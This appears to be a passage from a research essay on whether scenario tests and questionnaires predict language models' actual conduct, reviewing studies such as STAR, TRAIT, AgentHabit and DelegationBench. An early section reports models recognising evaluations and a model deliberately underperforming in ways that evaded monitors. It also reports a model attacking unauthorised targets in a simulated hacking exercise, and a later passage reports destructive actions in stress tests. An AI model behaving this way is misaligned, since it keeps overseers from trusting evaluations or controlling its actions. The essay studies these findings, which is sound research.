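A model that can tell tests from ordinary use could give its best answers only on tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of real use, and asked them which was which. It reports the area under the curve (AUROC), the probability that a random evaluation gets a higher "test" score than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

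These results show what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted. The transcripts came from coding tasks, chats and academic questions, so they don't show how well models recognize an SJT. But an SJT should be one of the easier cases, because real users rarely send a dozen workplace dilemmas with four options each.

Some models say without being asked that they may be taking a test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that during a test of political sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators that they seemed to be testing it. Anthropic later found that such remarks were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

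OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often a newer model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation, and the rate evidently depends a great deal on the test. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of deception and sabotage by the outside group Apollo Research, the rate for Astra was 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest.

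Such remarks are a poor measure of what a model has recognized. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page on Claude Mythos Preview, attributes a 30 percent rise in them mostly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, not to a large change in the model's reasoning about tests.

Models can also represent the difference between tests and real conversations without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models. A simple linear measure separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely predicted which prompts would produce such a sign. The measure may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark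 questions and real chats, but a model's failure to mention a test is still weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one.

A model may recognize a test without behaving differently. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness of an evaluation, the difference was about 57 percent. So visible test awareness doesn't explain Astra's improvement, though awareness the models didn't show still could. Apollo found a low rate of misbehavior in its own tests of Astra, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way because test awareness was so common and Apollo had little time for testing.

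Li and colleagues cite more direct evidence from several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness, and the models' behavior on safety tests changed. Test awareness may not always improve behavior. In a simulated hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might not be real. The institute couldn't tell how much this influenced the attacks. None of this work used an SJT, so it is still unknown how much recognizing a test raises SJT scores.

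### When the question is what one should do

A knowledge instruction asks for the best answer, so a model that gives the answer it rates best is not misreporting anything. If the chatbots recognized the SJTs as tests and tried to score well, they did what the researchers had asked.

A model could still misreport its judgment, like the nurse who picks the answer she expects the experts to prefer. Researchers could check for this by asking the model for plain advice in one conversation and for the experts' probable answer in another. Suppose the two differ on ten items. If the model's ordinary test answers match its guess about the experts on nine of them, its score reflects its prediction of the key more than its own advice. On situation 9 of the SJT-TW, the chatbots never chose the credited answer, so at least there they either didn't try to predict the experts or predicted them badly.

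A high score on a knowledge test is hard to fake, but a knowledge instruction doesn't prevent a model from doing worse than it could. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform when told to, in ways that evaded monitors designed to catch this.

### When the approved answer is a habit

Suppose a model answers that it would stay with the crying colleague in 96 percent of runs, both when it is told to answer honestly and when it is told to make a good impression. The model could be one that would behave this way with almost anyone, or one that has learned to describe itself favorably but would often do something else. Comparing the two instructions can't distinguish these cases, because in both the rate is already too high to rise much.

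Post-training is a likely source of such habits, since people generally want an assistant to be patient and considerate. It could change a model's behavior as much as its self-description, or it could change the self-description more. Xu and colleagues found that many models gave superficially friendly advice, which suggests that approved language can become a habit even where it doesn't suit the situation.

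Testing a model before and after post-training would help show where its desirable answers come from, but the earlier answers wouldn't be the honest ones, because a model's answers before post-training depend on who seems to be speaking in the text. Post-training may also improve a model's ability to recognize tests. Heidari and colleagues found that, in two sizes of the openly available model Olmo 3, the internal difference between tests and real use was present before post-training and became clearer after its first stage.

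Asking the model doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in interviews about its circumstances, the model's answers often include the caveat that they may be positive only because of its training. The caveat is sensible, but training could have produced it too.

The same document shows why the first condition is easier to meet for facts. When its instructions pressure it and it judges the harm to be low, the model sometimes asserts claims it knows to be false. Researchers can compare such a claim with the truth and with what the model says without that pressure. To check "I would stay with him", they would have to compare it with what the model does when someone is actually upset.

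### When the model plays a character

Okada and colleagues' characters provide a baseline and leave room for improvement, but the test then measures a character's answers rather than the model's own. If a model plays a disorganized man who claims to be tidy, the model is following instructions when the character fakes. It could portray him perfectly without any tendency to exaggerate when it answers as itself.

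Models are fairly good at answering in character. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) had five models invent people from 826 sets of personality questionnaire answers and then complete the questionnaire as those people. The new answers largely reflected the original ones.

The models also added details to the characters that the questionnaire didn't mention. When the researchers raised the answers to the maximum score for psychoticism, the share of GPT-4o's characters who were non-binary rose from 29 to 89 percent. A character's SJT answers could similarly contain the model's stereotypes about nurses or managers, which would then be scored as part of the character's judgment.

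One objection is that a chatbot's usual manner is also a character, created by post-training. Even if that's right, that character is the one most users deal with, so its answers are still worth testing. To show that this character fakes, researchers would have to give the model no other role and find that its answers improve when the stakes rise.

### What carries over from people

When the Belgian students faked, the loss of validity was more serious than the rise in scores. The same distinction applies to models. Suppose four models would stay with an upset person in 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent of real conversations. If their test answers put each rate ten points too high, the scores still rank the models correctly. If the answers put all four rates at 95 percent, the scores are useless for choosing between the models.

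Neither the average score nor its rise under a fake-good instruction can distinguish these cases. Correlations with the assigned profiles come closer, but Okada and colleagues report them for honest answers. The equivalent of the Belgian result would be the same correlation for answers given under the fake-good instruction. Even that correlation would show only whether the answers still matched a written description of the character, not whether they predicted anything the model does.

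Salecha and colleagues recommend combining self-reports with behavioral data. For an SJT, that would mean comparing a model's answers with its conduct in similar situations outside the test. There are too few independent models to estimate the correlation between answers and conduct precisely, but researchers could use many situations with each model and check whether it acts as it said it would. They would have to observe the conduct in settings that the model doesn't treat as tests. Otherwise both measures could improve together, as they might have for the Dutch medical applicants, and their agreement would look like validity.

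## From choosing an answer to acting on it

An assistant with access to a team's files runs out of storage and finds an old folder that belongs to someone else. Most people would agree that it should ask the owner before deleting anything. A claim that the model "asks first" could rest on four quite different observations:

| | What the researcher observes |
|---|---|
| Knowing | Given a list of responses, the model picks "ask the owner" as the best one. |
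| Recommending | A user wonders what to do about such a folder, and the model advises asking the owner. |
| Saying | In reply to "what would you do?", the model answers that it would ask. |
| Doing | In the middle of a task, with the power to delete the folder, the model asks. |

The high scores on teamwork and emotional intelligence tests are mostly evidence that a model knows the best response. The model could still give a user poor advice, or say that it would ask before deleting a folder and then delete it without asking because the task seemed urgent. It could also reliably ask first but say that it wouldn't.

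When a chatbot's job is to give advice, recommending something is an action, so someone who wants to know how it advises people can look at its advice. But good advice about the folder is only indirect evidence of what the model will do with it.

A claim about a model's character needs evidence of how the model acts, and one careful act isn't enough. A cautious assistant would have to ask before handling payments and calendars as well as folders, late in a long task as well as at the start, and next month as well as today. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) quotes a classic definition of personality as a stable characteristic "inferred from a pattern of behaviors", and a single test can't establish such a pattern.

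### Advice on 2,262 dilemmas

The largest SJT study of models' advice, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), uses a method called STAR. The researchers started with 260 statements from questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that could be turned into advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation to try this when upset at someone.

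A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, 2,480 in all. Each has one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted. The checkers seem to have paid attention, since the rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 percent when the researchers secretly paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements.

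Ten other people judged which action was preferable in each dilemma. The researchers also collected 20 replies to each dilemma from each of 25 models. The models answered in their own words, and Gemini 3 Flash matched each reply to one of the two actions. The researchers checked 100 replies, and Gemini's classifications agreed with theirs on all of them.

The trait-positive rate (TPR) is the share of answers that favor the action expressing the trait. In one impulsiveness dilemma, a flash sale for a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Booking now is the impulsive action. All ten people preferred to wait, so the human TPR is 0. Grok 4 advised booking in the reply that the researchers print. If it did so in 17 of its 20 replies, its TPR would be 17/20 = 0.85, which is 0.85 above the human TPR.

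Directional alignment asks only whether the model and the people lean the same way. It equals 1 if

(human TPR − 0.5) × (model TPR − 0.5) > 0

and 0 otherwise. For Grok's hypothetical 17 replies, the product is (0 − 0.5) × (0.85 − 0.5) = −0.175, so its directional alignment is 0. A model that advised booking in 8 of 20 replies would have a TPR of 0.40 and a product of 0.05, so it would score 1. That is a lenient standard, since this model would still tell two users in five to book a trip that nobody on the panel would have booked.

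Taubenfeld and colleagues calculated directional alignment for dilemmas where at least 80 percent of people agreed. Even some frontier models leaned against the majority in 15 to 20 percent of these. This was most common when agreement was below 90 percent. On those dilemmas, models with fewer than 25 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) often did little better than chance.

Some of the misses may come from the small panels. If the public were evenly divided on a dilemma, at least eight of ten people would still choose the same side about 11 percent of the time. A model that leaned the other way would then seem to violate a norm that doesn't exist. Panel size is a much weaker explanation for the misses on unanimous dilemmas, because ten people drawn from an evenly divided public would all agree only about once in 500 dilemmas.

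A majority can also be wrong, as with any scoring key based on consensus. In another dilemma, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as her team is. Ninety percent of the panel's votes favored hiding her fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it to build trust. The model's advice was unusual, but the mismatch doesn't show that it was bad.

When people were evenly split, more than 91 percent of a model's 20 replies favored the same action on average. Ten models from different series also agreed with one another at least 83 percent of the time, however divided people were. Ten coin flips would average 62 percent agreement by the same measure, so chance can't explain the models' agreement. Small panels exaggerate the contrast between people and models a little, because ten people would split evenly about one time in ten on a dilemma where 70 percent of the public prefer one action.

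A strong lean isn't necessarily a fault, and Taubenfeld and colleagues don't argue that a chatbot should vary its advice at random to match the population. But someone who asks a second chatbot for another opinion will usually get the same advice.

### What the models said about their own advice

STAR also compares the models' stated views with their recommendations. The models rated their agreement with the statements behind the dilemmas from 1 to 7. The researchers then looked at dilemmas where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed on an answer, because an obvious right answer could override a model's general tendency.

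All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. These results don't clearly contradict each other, because the midpoint of a rating scale doesn't correspond to half of a set of dilemmas. The dilemmas were also written to make both actions plausible, so a generally cautious adviser could recommend acting quickly in many close cases.

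The rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on where either scale has its midpoint. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within individual models, the advice for several traits tended to support the statements the model endorsed less. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret these negative relationships as a sign that the ratings predict little, not as a stable reversal.

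One of the study's three limits as evidence of conduct is that the prompt made each model recommend exactly one of the two actions in no more than two sentences. Without this rule, most models often said that both options were possible. A good adviser might tell the Iceland customer to spend two of the five minutes checking a bank balance, but the rule didn't allow that answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues reply that users do sometimes insist on a clear recommendation. That is true, but their results describe models under that pressure.

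Each conversation also ended after one reply. Real users add facts, object and ask again, and a model may change its advice when they do. The researchers cite other work to argue that the tendencies would persist in longer interactions, but they didn't test this.

Finally, the study did not measure behavior. The models gave advice, and the people judged which action was preferable without saying what they would do themselves. STAR is therefore good evidence about how models advise people, but weak evidence about how impulsively a model would act if it could spend money itself.

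### TRAIT

A scenario test can also try to measure the model's own personality. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) built TRAIT, a set of 8,000 SJT items. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 questionnaire items into 1,600 descriptions of behavior and to place each description in five everyday situations. Each item has two options that express the trait and two that don't, and in a sample of 200 items, two psychologists could tell which were which 97.5 percent of the time. Popa and colleagues took the dark-trait items for their faking experiment from TRAIT.

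One extraversion item comes from the statement "I'm outgoing and sociable". In it, a user walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. The options are to start walking alone, keep the social walks, take up a quiet hobby, or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class.

The question in this item is "What should I do?", so the model is advising a user. Lee and colleagues count its answer toward the model's extraversion. But the model may suggest walking alone only because the user wants peace, and a very sociable person could give the same advice.

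TRAIT does reduce some practical problems. The eight models in its validation, mostly small ones that are now obsolete, refused 54 percent of the items on a standard Big Five questionnaire when they could answer freely, compared with 3 percent of TRAIT's Big Five items. Reversing the order of the options also affected fewer answers, 34 percent instead of 62, though the order should not have affected any.

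Each description comes with five situations, which allow a rough check on whether a model has a tendency that holds across them. For agreeableness, the models chose the same kind of option in all five situations for only 12 percent of descriptions, and split three to two for 52 percent. Coin flips would give about 6 percent and 62 percent. The models were much more consistent on narcissism, choosing the same kind of option in all five situations for 61 percent of descriptions.

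Lee and colleagues point out that people also adapt to situations, and that an agreeable person shouldn't agree to everything. Still, when a model's choices vary with the situation, its average agreeableness score is a poor guide to what it would choose in any one situation. Lee and colleagues didn't test open-ended replies or longer conversations, so TRAIT doesn't show whether models act in line with the answers they choose.

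### Police officers on paper

*Measure what Matters* comes closer to testing whether SJT answers predict something else. Its scenarios put the model in the role of a police officer. Psychologists wrote 20 of them, and a language model generated many variations. Each scenario has six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO personality trait: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

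The researchers wrote descriptions of fictional officers, such as a "Problem Solver" and an "Avoider", and had models answer as those officers. They collected about 4 million responses, and the main results come from Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google. They also tested the same characters on EmoBench, which covers emotional understanding, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

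Agreeableness scores from the SJT correlated .70 with EmoBench scores, compared with .51 for those from a HEXACO questionnaire. The researchers conclude that choices in a situation predict behavior better than self-descriptions. More agreeable, open, emotional and humble characters tended to do better on EmoBench and worse on TruthfulQA. More conscientious and extraverted characters tended to show the opposite pattern.

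Some of this opposition may come from the test's format, because choosing the agreeable response means not choosing the conscientious one. If each trait's score were the share of times a character picked that trait's option, the six shares would add up to 1, so a benchmark score that rose with some of them would have to fall with others. The researchers used a statistical model instead of simple shares, which may reduce this effect but doesn't obviously remove it.

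The larger problem is that EmoBench is another written test. A model that convincingly plays an officer described as avoiding people and not caring how they feel will pick detached responses in the police scenarios and probably miss emotional cues on EmoBench. The Avoider did score extremely low on EmoBench. Both scores follow from the same description, so they would correlate even if the model behaved differently when it answered real calls from the public.

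The SJT's ability to predict scores on EmoBench, another written test, still suggests that it measures something broader than its own 20 situations. A test that failed to predict even EmoBench would be a poor candidate for predicting conduct. But the correlation was measured across characters played mostly by one small model, so it doesn't show that the SJT could rank different models. To learn about conduct, researchers could have a model play the same officers in a simulated incident where other people respond, facts change and the model has to decide what to do next.

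The test also gives limited evidence that characters are stable across situations. Its scores barely changed when the researchers repeated it, but this only shows consistency between runs. The scenario explained 39 percent of the variation in choices, while the average effect of the character explained about 4 percent.

### Questionnaires and replies to real questions

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' self-descriptions with their results on a task closer to their normal work. They gave eight open models standard questionnaires about values and the Big Five. They also took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies, and calculated how likely each model was to write each reply.

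The researchers used earlier data from 681 people to decide what each reply expressed. These people had filled in questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted toward agreeableness if agreeable people tended to identify with it. A model's agreeableness was the average log-probability it assigned to those replies.

Different questionnaires produced similar rankings of a model's values and traits, with average correlations of .74 and .77. Correlations between questionnaires and replies were much lower, from .11 to .31.

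The figures for individual models are too noisy to interpret. With only five traits to rank, the correlation between two random rankings averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it's not surprising that the Big Five correlations for single models range from −.80 to .90. The averages are more reliable, and the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

People's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with, so the two measures aren't unrelated. But rating a reply as similar to one's own thinking is also a self-report. The link may be stronger in people partly because they described themselves both times, while the models described themselves once and produced text the other time.

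The study offers a good explanation of why models look so consistent on questionnaires. The models could easily tell which trait a questionnaire item measured, but they could hardly ever do so for the realistic replies. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire items to be less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. For example, they changed "Is talkative" to a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. After the rewriting, the traits explained 24 percent of the variation in Big Five answers, down from 49 percent. Random grouping would explain about 9 percent.

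So some of the apparent personality came from recognizing words like "talkative" or "forgiving". The rewritten items also agreed slightly better with the replies, which is encouraging for SJTs because they describe situations instead of naming traits. However, the researchers chose the replies in advance, and a model might have written something else. Even a likely reply is only one turn of a conversation.

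### Intentions that last one conversation

Broad traits predict particular actions only weakly even in people, so when a personality questionnaire fails to predict a model's behavior, the reason may lie more with the questionnaire than with the model. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported traits didn't consistently predict what they did in five tasks. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) followed this up with more specific questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They note that people's traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behavior, while the correlation for stated intentions averages about .47.

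One study tested 11 models on four tasks: a card game that rewards some risk, a test of whether the model gives in to social pressure, a test of whether its stated confidence is consistent, and a test of stereotyped associations. Before each task, the models answered questions about the specific behavior it measured, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully. They completed the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones.

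Each model ran under 54 combinations of settings, such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness. The correlations show whether a model's behavior changed along with its answers across those settings. The last column shows how closely its behavior in one kind of session matched its behavior in the other.

| Task | Answers and behavior, same conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in the two kinds of session |
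|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Giving in to pressure | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk in the card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the first three tasks averaged .40, about as high as in people. The Big Five predicted nothing in either arrangement.

The result for social pressure matters most for SJTs. A model's answers predicted whether it would give in, but only while those answers were still in the conversation. When the researchers asked the questions in a separate conversation, the model's answers stayed fairly stable but its behavior changed. The questions had apparently influenced the behavior they were supposed to predict, perhaps because a model that has just written that it will resist pressure tends to continue in the same way.

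This comparison doesn't show whether models give in consistently when they haven't answered the questionnaire first. Testing that would require correlating their behavior across two sessions without the questionnaire. If that behavior didn't correlate either, the models would have no stable tendency for any test to predict.

On the stereotype task, behavior was almost perfectly stable and the answers predicted it well, but in the wrong direction. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it produced more stereotyped associations. A model's answer can therefore help predict its behavior even when the answer is not true.

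Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more stable but didn't restore the link with behavior. This is another reason to be careful when interpreting the fictional police officers' answers, which were also very stable.

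### Everyday tasks

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, had 18 models do longer everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or limiting a child's tablet use. Each model did all 86 tasks three times. The models could search the web, run code and ask questions of a simulated user, who could then request revisions. Another model classified each of the 4,644 records on 23 kinds of behavior, including how the tested model handled missing information and conflicting requirements from the user.

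The researchers also asked 14 of the models multiple-choice questions about how they typically behaved. On average, a model's usual answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9 percent of the 23 questions. Random choice would match on 33.3 percent, so the average was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 34.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

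Even this small advantage may not come from self-knowledge. Many of the models behaved alike, so someone who knew what models usually do could predict a particular model's behavior well without knowing anything about that model. A fairer baseline would be to predict the most common behavior among the other models on each question. If that matched on more than half of the questions, a model's own answers would predict its behavior less accurately than the baseline.

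The match was poor even though the models had stable habits. When the researchers built a profile of each model from half of the tasks and tried to find the same model among profiles from the other half, they succeeded 90 percent of the time. Asking models about their habits evidently reveals only some of them.

Kocielnik and colleagues found the closest link between answers and behavior in Claude 4.5 Haiku, the model whose answers matched its behavior least in the everyday tasks. These results are compatible because the first study measured whether answers and behavior varied together across settings, while the second tested whether the model could name its most common behavior. Neither study alone is enough to call the model generally honest or generally wrong about itself.

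A model's answers can differ from its actions even if it wasn't presenting itself favorably. Song, Yang and colleagues also told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behavior on each of the 23 dimensions, and the average rate of these behaviors rose only from 3.6 to 23 percent. The model used decorative symbols almost every time it was told to, but it handled missing information as requested in only 12 percent of runs. If direct instructions have so little effect on behavior, a sincere answer to "what would you do?" may not have much either.

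These habits are mostly matters of working style. Leaving an assumption unstated can waste a user's money, but it doesn't test kindness or integrity. A model's answers could match its behavior more or less closely when the stakes are higher.

Models in the same family also don't necessarily share stable habits. The GPT-5.6 models had very similar profiles (0.93, where 1 means identical), but similarity among the Claude models averaged 0.77, slightly below the 0.80 average for all pairs of models. A finding about Claude Haiku may not hold for Claude Opus, so a claim about character should name the version.

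### When the option to ask isn't on the list

*DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether models ask for permission when they should, closely parallels the folder example. Models first judged a proposed action in each of 48 scenarios, choosing either to act or to ask the user. They then received the same scenarios as tasks that required tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging.

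The models always had a way to ask, so they weren't forced to go ahead. But when judging, a model saw a specific action and a list that included asking, whereas when acting, it had to come up with the action itself and nothing mentioned permission. A model could therefore recognize that an action needed approval and still fail to consider approval while working on the task.

Standard SJTs have the same weakness, because they list the good response among the options. In the folder case, the hard part may be noticing that there is a decision to make. A busy assistant could delete the folder without considering the question that the test would present.

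In *DelegationBench*, the models' judgments gave some information about their actions. But on 29 scenarios where the researchers could check the exact action, the order of the models by how often they judged that they should act differed from their order by how often they took the proposed action. Someone who chose the model with the most cautious judgments could end up with one of the less cautious models in practice.

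*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) recommends measuring such gaps by comparing, for each scenario, what a model judges to be right as an observer with what it does in a matched situation. Averages across scenarios can hide contradictions. If a model judges that it should refuse in five of ten scenarios but refuses only in the other five, both rates are 50 percent even though it acted against its judgment every time.

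*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the gap between knowing the right action and taking it widens sharply when models act autonomously. In stress tests set in simulated companies, models that scored well on tests of moral judgment sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or others put pressure on them. Researchers design these stress tests to provoke bad behavior, so the results don't show how often it happens. They do show that a high score on a judgment test doesn't rule out harmful conduct.

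### Are scenario tests better than questionnaires?

The case for scenario tests is that their questions are more specific and make the trait being measured less obvious. In people, specific intentions predict actions better than broad traits do. In models, answers to less obvious questionnaire items matched the models' likely replies slightly more closely. Models also refuse fewer scenario questions. For these reasons, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recommends replacing abstract questionnaires with tests close to the tasks models do.

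Scenario tests can also let a model answer in its own words, so that a list of options doesn't influence its answer. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) used such tests to check whether changing a model's internal activity changed the personality it expressed. One item describes children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, and the model has to answer the question "What would you do?"

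But a "would do" SJT, like the dog item, is still a self-report, only about a particular situation. The model can't walk over to the children, so it can say it would without having to do it. If post-training has taught it to describe itself as brave and caring, it can do so in response to a story as easily as in response to "I am a caring person". A "should do" SJT avoids this problem because it tests knowledge, but it doesn't measure what the model would do.

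Better-chosen traits don't seem to solve the problem either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire based on how models differ from one another rather than on human traits. Its scores still failed to track behavior, except for verbosity. According to the paper, a model used as a judge may also agree with other models' self-reports when human raters don't, so a test can look valid if no people check it.

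Scenario tests are probably better than questionnaires for finding out what advice a model gives, especially when it answers in its own words. STAR shows that the two methods can give different pictures of the same model, and a scenario test has the advantage of eliciting an actual recommendation. Scenario tests may plausibly be better at predicting actions too, but this is mostly untested. The SJT was the better predictor in *Measure what Matters*, with a correlation of .70 against .51, but it was predicting the results of another written test.

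Nobody seems to have compared a scenario test and a questionnaire as predictors of the same models' behavior in longer tasks. The AgentHabit tasks would make this fairly easy. For each kind of behavior, researchers could write several SJT items, such as one about a user who wants a travel plan but hasn't said whether they have a car. They could give the same models these items, a questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, and see which set of answers better predicts whether a model asks about the car, states its assumption or silently plans a road trip.

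## Whether the construct carries over from people to models

The evidence that SJT scores predict anything comes from comparing people with one another. People with higher scores tend to do slightly better at work, with a correlation of about .20. Applying that finding to a model assumes that whatever links scores to performance in people also links them in models.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an SJT measures the same construct in models as in people, and the evidence from other psychological tests is mostly against it. This assumption matters a great deal for claims about how a model behaves, but much less for claims about what it knows.

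### Why scores predict anything in people

People usually learn what works in a team by working in teams. Someone who has learned to raise a disagreement in private has probably also practiced doing it. Personality can also link what people know to what they do. In Lievens and Motowidlo's account, agreeable people tend to believe that agreeable behavior works and to behave agreeably themselves. So a person's score can indicate habits that the test doesn't measure.

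A model can learn from text what works in a team, while its conduct also depends on its post-training, its tools and the prompt. Its knowledge and its conduct may not go together. These made-up numbers show what could happen:

| Person | SJT score | Disagreements handled well, out of 10 | Model | SJT score | Disagreements handled well, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | A | 14 | 5 |
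| Ben | 11 | 4 | B | 16 | 8 |
| Carla | 14 | 6 | C | 18 | 6 |
| Dev | 17 | 8 | D | 20 | 4 |
| Eva | 20 | 7 | E | 22 | 7 |

Score and outcome correlate .80 among the people, far more strongly than on any real SJT, but 0 among the models. Eva and model D have the same score, but Eva handles seven disagreements well and model D handles four. The models score four points higher than the people on average. Going by the pattern in people, they should handle about 7.1 disagreements well, but they average 6, the same as the people.

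Real tests have produced similar failures. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reports that 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match their behavior in practical tasks, and that some correlations were negative. These tests mostly ask about attitudes, so an SJT that asks for the best response might do better. But someone would have to check that, just as they would have to check whether the English translation of the SJT-TW predicts teamwork as the German original does.

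### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members with the same standing on the construct have the same expected answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a stricter definition, under which the whole distribution of answers must be the same:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the construct and g for the group. A simple model of one item is

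X = α + λξ + ε,

where α is the expected answer when ξ is 0, λ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the construct, and ε is noise.

Suppose ξ is knowledge of teamwork, and λ is the same for people and models on every item. But α is .50 for people and .75 for models, perhaps because the wording of the options gives models an extra clue. A person and a model with ξ = 0 have the same knowledge, but the person would match the key half the time and the model three quarters of the time. Over the 24 picks of the SJT-TW, the model would match the key six more times, which is more than Claude's actual lead of 5.2 points over the pilot applicants.

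To test for invariance, researchers would need answers to every item from large samples of people and models. They would estimate α and λ separately in each group and check whether the same values fit both. Equal loadings alone would not justify comparing the groups' averages, as the example shows. Researchers can easily recruit a few hundred people, but there may not be a few hundred language models that differ from one another as much as unrelated people do.

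Sühr and colleagues illustrate the method with a Big Five questionnaire statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait explained about 36 percent of the variance in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, or about 6 percent of the variance.

That comparison is less informative than it looks, because differences between runs of one model needn't resemble differences between models. GPT-4's answers varied because the software selected tokens at random and because earlier answers stayed in the conversation, and its answers to 18 of the 60 items didn't vary at all. The authors acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. Their result still shows that we can't assume the questionnaire has the same structure in models as in people. *Challenging the Validity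 of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, points out that psychologists examine this assumption thoroughly even when they move a test from one group of people to another.

The SJT-TW results also hint at a problem. The chatbots matched the key more often than the applicants overall, but less often on seven of the 24 picks. If the test measured one kind of knowledge in the same way in both groups, and the chatbots had more of it, they should do better on essentially every pick. However, an SJT usually measures several things at once, and the chatbots could be better than people at some and worse at others.

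### Who is the test-taker?

Before testing for invariance, researchers have to decide what counts as one member of the population. It could be a model, one version of a model, a character that a model plays, or a single run. The choice depends on the claim, so someone who wants to know whether a higher-scoring model will be a better teammate needs to compare models.

This is difficult because many models are closely related. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 entries, many of them built from a few original models. Versions also change quickly, so a study of this year's models may not apply to next year's. Treating repeated runs of one model as separate participants exaggerates the sample size, and those runs can't show how models differ.

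The choice can completely change the result. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) had each model answer as different characters. They created 1,250 test-takers per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as one that mentions liking to remodel homes, with five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale. Every test-taker completed a 300-item Big Five inventory, a second Big Five questionnaire with 44 items, and 11 tests of related attributes.

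The updated version of the study covers 18 models. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated .90 on average, compared with about zero for Llama 2 models without post-training. GPT-4o's scores were also clearly less related to scores for other traits, as they should be if the questionnaires distinguish between traits. One version of Google's PaLM model trained to follow instructions had reliabilities in the mid to high .90s, while the version without that training had alphas from −.55 to .67.

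These results show that some models can play a character consistently across questionnaires, but not that the questionnaires can distinguish GPT-4o from another model, because each analysis compared characters played by the same model. The 11 other tests were also questionnaires, and a model that understands the words will presumably have an agreeable character deny being aggressive, whatever the model does elsewhere. In another experiment, models told to adopt particular traits also expressed them in social media posts. Writing posts is closer to behavior than answering a questionnaire, but it still shows how well the models follow a description.

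The peer-reviewed version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, that the method can test how well an AI evaluation predicts real-world behavior. The method could do this if researchers replaced the related questionnaires with observations of what models do.

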